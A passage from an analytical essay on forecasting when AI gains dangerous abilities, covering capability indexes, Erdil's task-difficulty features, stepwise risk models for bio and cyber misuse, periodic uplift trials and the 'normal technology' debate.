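A single scale can also mislead forecasters, because it assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall ability predicted. Several of them scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted. The index could therefore be accurate on average and still give the wrong date for a particular dangerous skill, especially one that depends on laboratory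 work or persuasion rather than the mathematics and reasoning that many benchmarks test.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a forum post, estimates four abilities and compares models with groups of people on each. It finds that models have passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead in fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems). If the trend continues in a straight line, models will overtake the top human groups in fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. But four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups slightly differently, which shifts those dates by a few months to years.

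## Forecasting from bottlenecks, training data and feedback

When every model fails at a task, forecasters can't extend a trend in test results to estimate when one will succeed. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, calls these "pre-emergence" tasks and argues that forecasters should work out from first principles how hard they are for a machine. He points to a table that Andrew Ng published in 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, programming, image generation and mathematics, which dominated discussion of AI by 2025. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do passably.

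### What makes a task hard for a machine

Erdil's estimate draws on how much computation the brain uses, how much training data is available, how hard feedback is to get and how long the skill has been evolving.

He puts the brain's computation at roughly 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so a human education takes around 10^24 operations. The training of leading models passed that total in about 2023. So when AI can't do something a person can, a shortage of computing power is probably no longer the reason. But the estimate covers the whole brain, so it sets the same limit for every mental task and can't be used to rank them.

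Models also learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a machine has as much computation as a person and more data but still does worse at a task, the brain must have a better way of learning it. Erdil argues that evolution could not have supplied the skill itself, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections hold perhaps 100 terabytes. Evolution could only improve the brain's design and learning methods. Like Moravec, he thinks it improved them most for old skills that mattered for survival, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old too, but he thinks an animal gained little from being good at it while the rest of its species was bad at it.

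Feedback matters because a developer can train a model by trial and error if each attempt is easy to grade. Narayanan rejects the evolutionary story but agrees about feedback, and suggests in AI as Normal Technology that a lack of ways to check AI reasoning may limit it. A developer can have a program play millions of games of chess and score each one by who won, but can't have it write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which were good.

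In December 2024 Erdil used these ideas to predict the order in which AI would take over different kinds of work, but gave no dates. He expected the early ones to include the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing, digital art and parts of senior management. He expected AI to replace surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics later.

### Two cases, scored afterwards

The table rates written virology troubleshooting and laboratory work on Erdil's features. The ratings are rough judgements made with hindsight.

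| Feature | Written troubleshooting | Laboratory work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age | recent | old |
| Training data | plentiful text | some video, little record of touch |
| Cost of feedback | low if experts can grade answers, high if each needs an experiment | high |
| Brain's computation | same limit | same limit |
| Prediction | early | late |
| What happened by 2025 | o3 beat 94% of experts | AI gave novices no clear gain |

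Both predictions look right, but the second is right partly by accident. Erdil's account is about machines doing a task themselves, whereas in the novice trial the physical work was done by people, who already had the eyesight and dexterity that evolved over a very long time. So a forecast that robots will be late to work in laboratories doesn't imply that a chatbot will be little help to a person.

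The account also fits the details of that trial poorly. AI looked most useful in cell culture, which depends heavily on hands and eyes, and often gave wrong advice about choosing pieces of DNA, a recent skill that people have written about at length. Newer models reportedly make fewer of these mistakes, so one could say that the prediction was correct and merely took another year. The account is hard to prove wrong because it predicts the order in which abilities will arrive but not when.

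Troubleshooting shows how much discretion the rater has. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have said that feedback was hard to get, since finding out whether advice works means repeating an experiment, and so predicted a late date. It became obvious that written records were enough only after models had done well on a written test.

The features can also suggest opposite forecasts. Choosing which AI experiments to run is a recent skill, and the best researchers are thought to be far ahead of the median. Erdil treats a large gap among people with equal training as a sign that AI will learn a skill early. But feedback on a research choice is slow and costly, which suggests a late date, and so far AI has been slow to learn this skill. Erdil doesn't say how to weigh the features. Persuasion is also hard to place, because someone could class it with communication, as Erdil might, or argue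 that winning allies was among the most valuable things an early human could do.

Readers have also questioned using the gap between people as a measure. In a forum discussion of Erdil's essay, one commenter pointed out that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player however much they trained, although movement is ancient. Another replied that the old skills are walking and running, not those sports, and that the gap there is small, since the fastest marathon takes about two hours and an ordinary person could walk the distance in nine. The same commenter added that an average chess player given 4.5 times as long as a champion would still lose. I think the reply is fair about running, but it means that someone has to decide which version of a skill is the old one before the measure is useful.

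Erdil gives one dated estimate, for human-level AI in general. He assumes that finding learning methods as good as the brain's will take between 10^30 operations, the most that AI research could have used so far, and 10^45, his upper limit for evolution. If each of the 15 powers of ten in that range is equally likely, and the total computation used by AI research grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will cover three of them. That gives a 20% chance, which he halves to 10% in case the model is wrong. He thinks the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for worse methods with more computation. The estimate depends almost entirely on spreading the probability evenly, and it can't be used to predict which dangerous ability would come first.

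### Forecasting a threat by its steps

Even a correct forecast of when AI will gain one ability isn't enough to date a threat that requires several. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits a risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. It then splits the chance of success into steps.

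Take a threat with three steps that succeed 30%, 5% and 50% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of completing all three is:

0.30 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0075, or 0.75%

If AI raises the first step's chance of success to 90%, the total triples to 2.25%, but it can't exceed 5% until the second step improves, however good AI becomes at the other two. A forecaster who watched only the first step would see AI turn a likely failure into a likely success, and might wrongly conclude that the whole threat was now likely.

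Tripling the second step's probability, from 5% to 15%, would raise the total as much as tripling the first's. The second step is the bottleneck because its probability can rise further, proportionally, before reaching 100%. Making the second step certain would multiply the total by 20, while making the first certain would multiply it by 3.3.

A small chance of success can still matter if there are many attempts. Twenty attempts a year at 0.75% give an average of 0.15 successes a year, and at 2.25% they give 0.45. If the better odds also attract enough new attackers to triple the number of attempts, the average becomes 1.35, nine times the original. Murray and colleagues say they don't yet model how the odds of success affect the number of people who try.

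Multiplying average success rates gives the wrong total when the same people tend to succeed at every step. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete the three steps 50%, 10% and 80% of the time, while the rest manage 10%, 0% and 20%. The averages are still 30%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.75%. But skilled attackers complete the whole chain 4% of the time and the others never do, so the true total is 2%. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking how likely each step is for someone who has completed the earlier ones. In this example, the second step rises from 5% to 8.3% and the third from 50% to 80%, which gives the correct 2%. AI can also raise several success rates at once. A model that doubled all three would multiply the original total by eight.

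Attackers can also find another way to complete a step. If a different method for the second step works 20% of the time, and an attacker can try both methods independently, that step succeeds 24% of the time and the overall chance of success rises from 0.75% to 3.6%. If trying one method rules out the other, the attacker will choose the better one, and the overall chance will be 3%. A forecast can include only the routes that somebody has thought of. A model of this kind would normally include an allowance for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

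Human ideas of difficulty can still enter the forecast through experts' estimates. The method relies on experts because data on real attacks using AI are scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking and used nine experts. Experts are told the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model can do, and they estimate how often an attacker using that model would complete a step in a real attack. The method assumes that the model can also do every easier task and encourages experts to infer its broader abilities. This inference is risky for AI, especially when tasks are ranked by how long people took to solve them, as they are in Cybench.

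Experts may still notice wrong probabilities. Murray and colleagues sent 12 probabilities, three of them secretly falsified, to a security specialist who was reviewing the risk without AI. He objected to all three. But he was only one person, and he was judging attacks with a long history.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that such estimates are worth making. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the probabilities are only personal judgements, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model of AI risk to base them on. Murray and colleagues answer that a numerical estimate can at least be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, forecasters have to revise it. This check works for common cyberattacks, but an epidemic expected once in centuries is too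 rare to test a forecast in time, so forecasters have to rely more on evidence about individual steps.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes testing each measurable step of an attack separately under realistic conditions. Forecasters would then need less expert opinion to estimate the risk of an attack from benchmark results.

### Regular trials and forecasts made beforehand

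Luca Righetti, who helped run the novice trial, wants researchers to run similar trials perhaps twice a year. In his post for METR, he explains that a trial takes months, while companies release a model within days or weeks of finishing it. He would therefore keep the quick benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check what the scores mean. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

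Righetti's plan works only if a company can reverse a release. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Righetti also excludes cases where the danger between trials would be intolerable. Each result would also describe models that were already months old. At the doubling rate that The Information reported, the length of tasks AI can complete more than triples between one trial and the next.

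Safeguards take months to build, so Righetti advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed, and to consider in advance which results would trigger their use. His earlier estimate in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* illustrates a possible trigger. If AI enabled 10 more in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of operational risk, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Reviewers reached similar figures, all with high uncertainty.

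Suppose a company set its trigger at a gain of 10 percentage points. A safety margin would mean acting on the highest gain consistent with the data instead of the most likely one. In the 2025 trial, the AI group did slightly worse, but a true gain of up to about 7 points is consistent with the data. With that margin, those models would have stayed below a 10-point trigger but crossed a 5-point one. The margin would also have to account for newer models and for the trial's use of simpler tasks than the one in Righetti's estimate.

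Applying such a rule well requires a large trial. It would need about 160 people in each group, twice as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 16.6%. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a wider concern among experts that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline.

Righetti found it useful that people had committed to predictions before the 2025 result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the success rates and to record how their estimates of biological risk would change depending on what the trial found. Committing in advance makes it harder to dismiss a surprising result afterwards, and it would be a good way to test Erdil's features. Someone could rate a list of skills today, predict the order in which AI will learn them, and leave the ratings unchanged. Agreement after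 a result is weaker evidence. The panel's risk estimates moved closer together, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

### Adapting instead of predicting

Narayanan thinks the search for better forecasts is mostly a mistake. His example in AI as Normal Technology is self-driving cars. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and there was little doubt that the technology would eventually work. Policymakers didn't need to predict a breakthrough to start planning for drivers who would lose their jobs. They had plenty of time to plan but mostly didn't use it. AI as Normal Technology also warns institutions against "the false comfort of prediction".

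Narayanan and Kapoor accept the objection that a few people can misuse AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The journalist Derek Thompson set out the wider dispute in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreeing with much of their economic argument but not with their view of the risks. In their response, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say that their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society can protect itself, and that it never depended on slow adoption.

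Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have searched for software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. The tools were free to everyone, and defenders came to rely on them. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that early internet attacks did great damage before defences caught up, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes even the claim about slow adoption. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an official prediction tool, but 76% of doctors in one survey were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with a handful of AI companies, governments and armed forces, whose use of AI could matter more than everyone else's.

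For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences that would help whether or not AI was involved, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. In the three-step example, if AI raises the chance of completing the first step from 30% to 90%, and screening cuts the third from 50% to 15%, the overall chance of success is 0.675%, slightly lower than before. Defenders therefore don't need to forecast which step AI will improve, provided that they can make another step harder and attackers can't avoid it.

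Defenders need to know roughly how long they have. Maintainers have patched very few of the candidate flaws that Anthropic's search found, and downloadable models are only months behind the best. A town hospital that has to replace its software needs longer than that. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of measures includes early warning systems, and someone has to decide in advance which abilities those systems should watch for.
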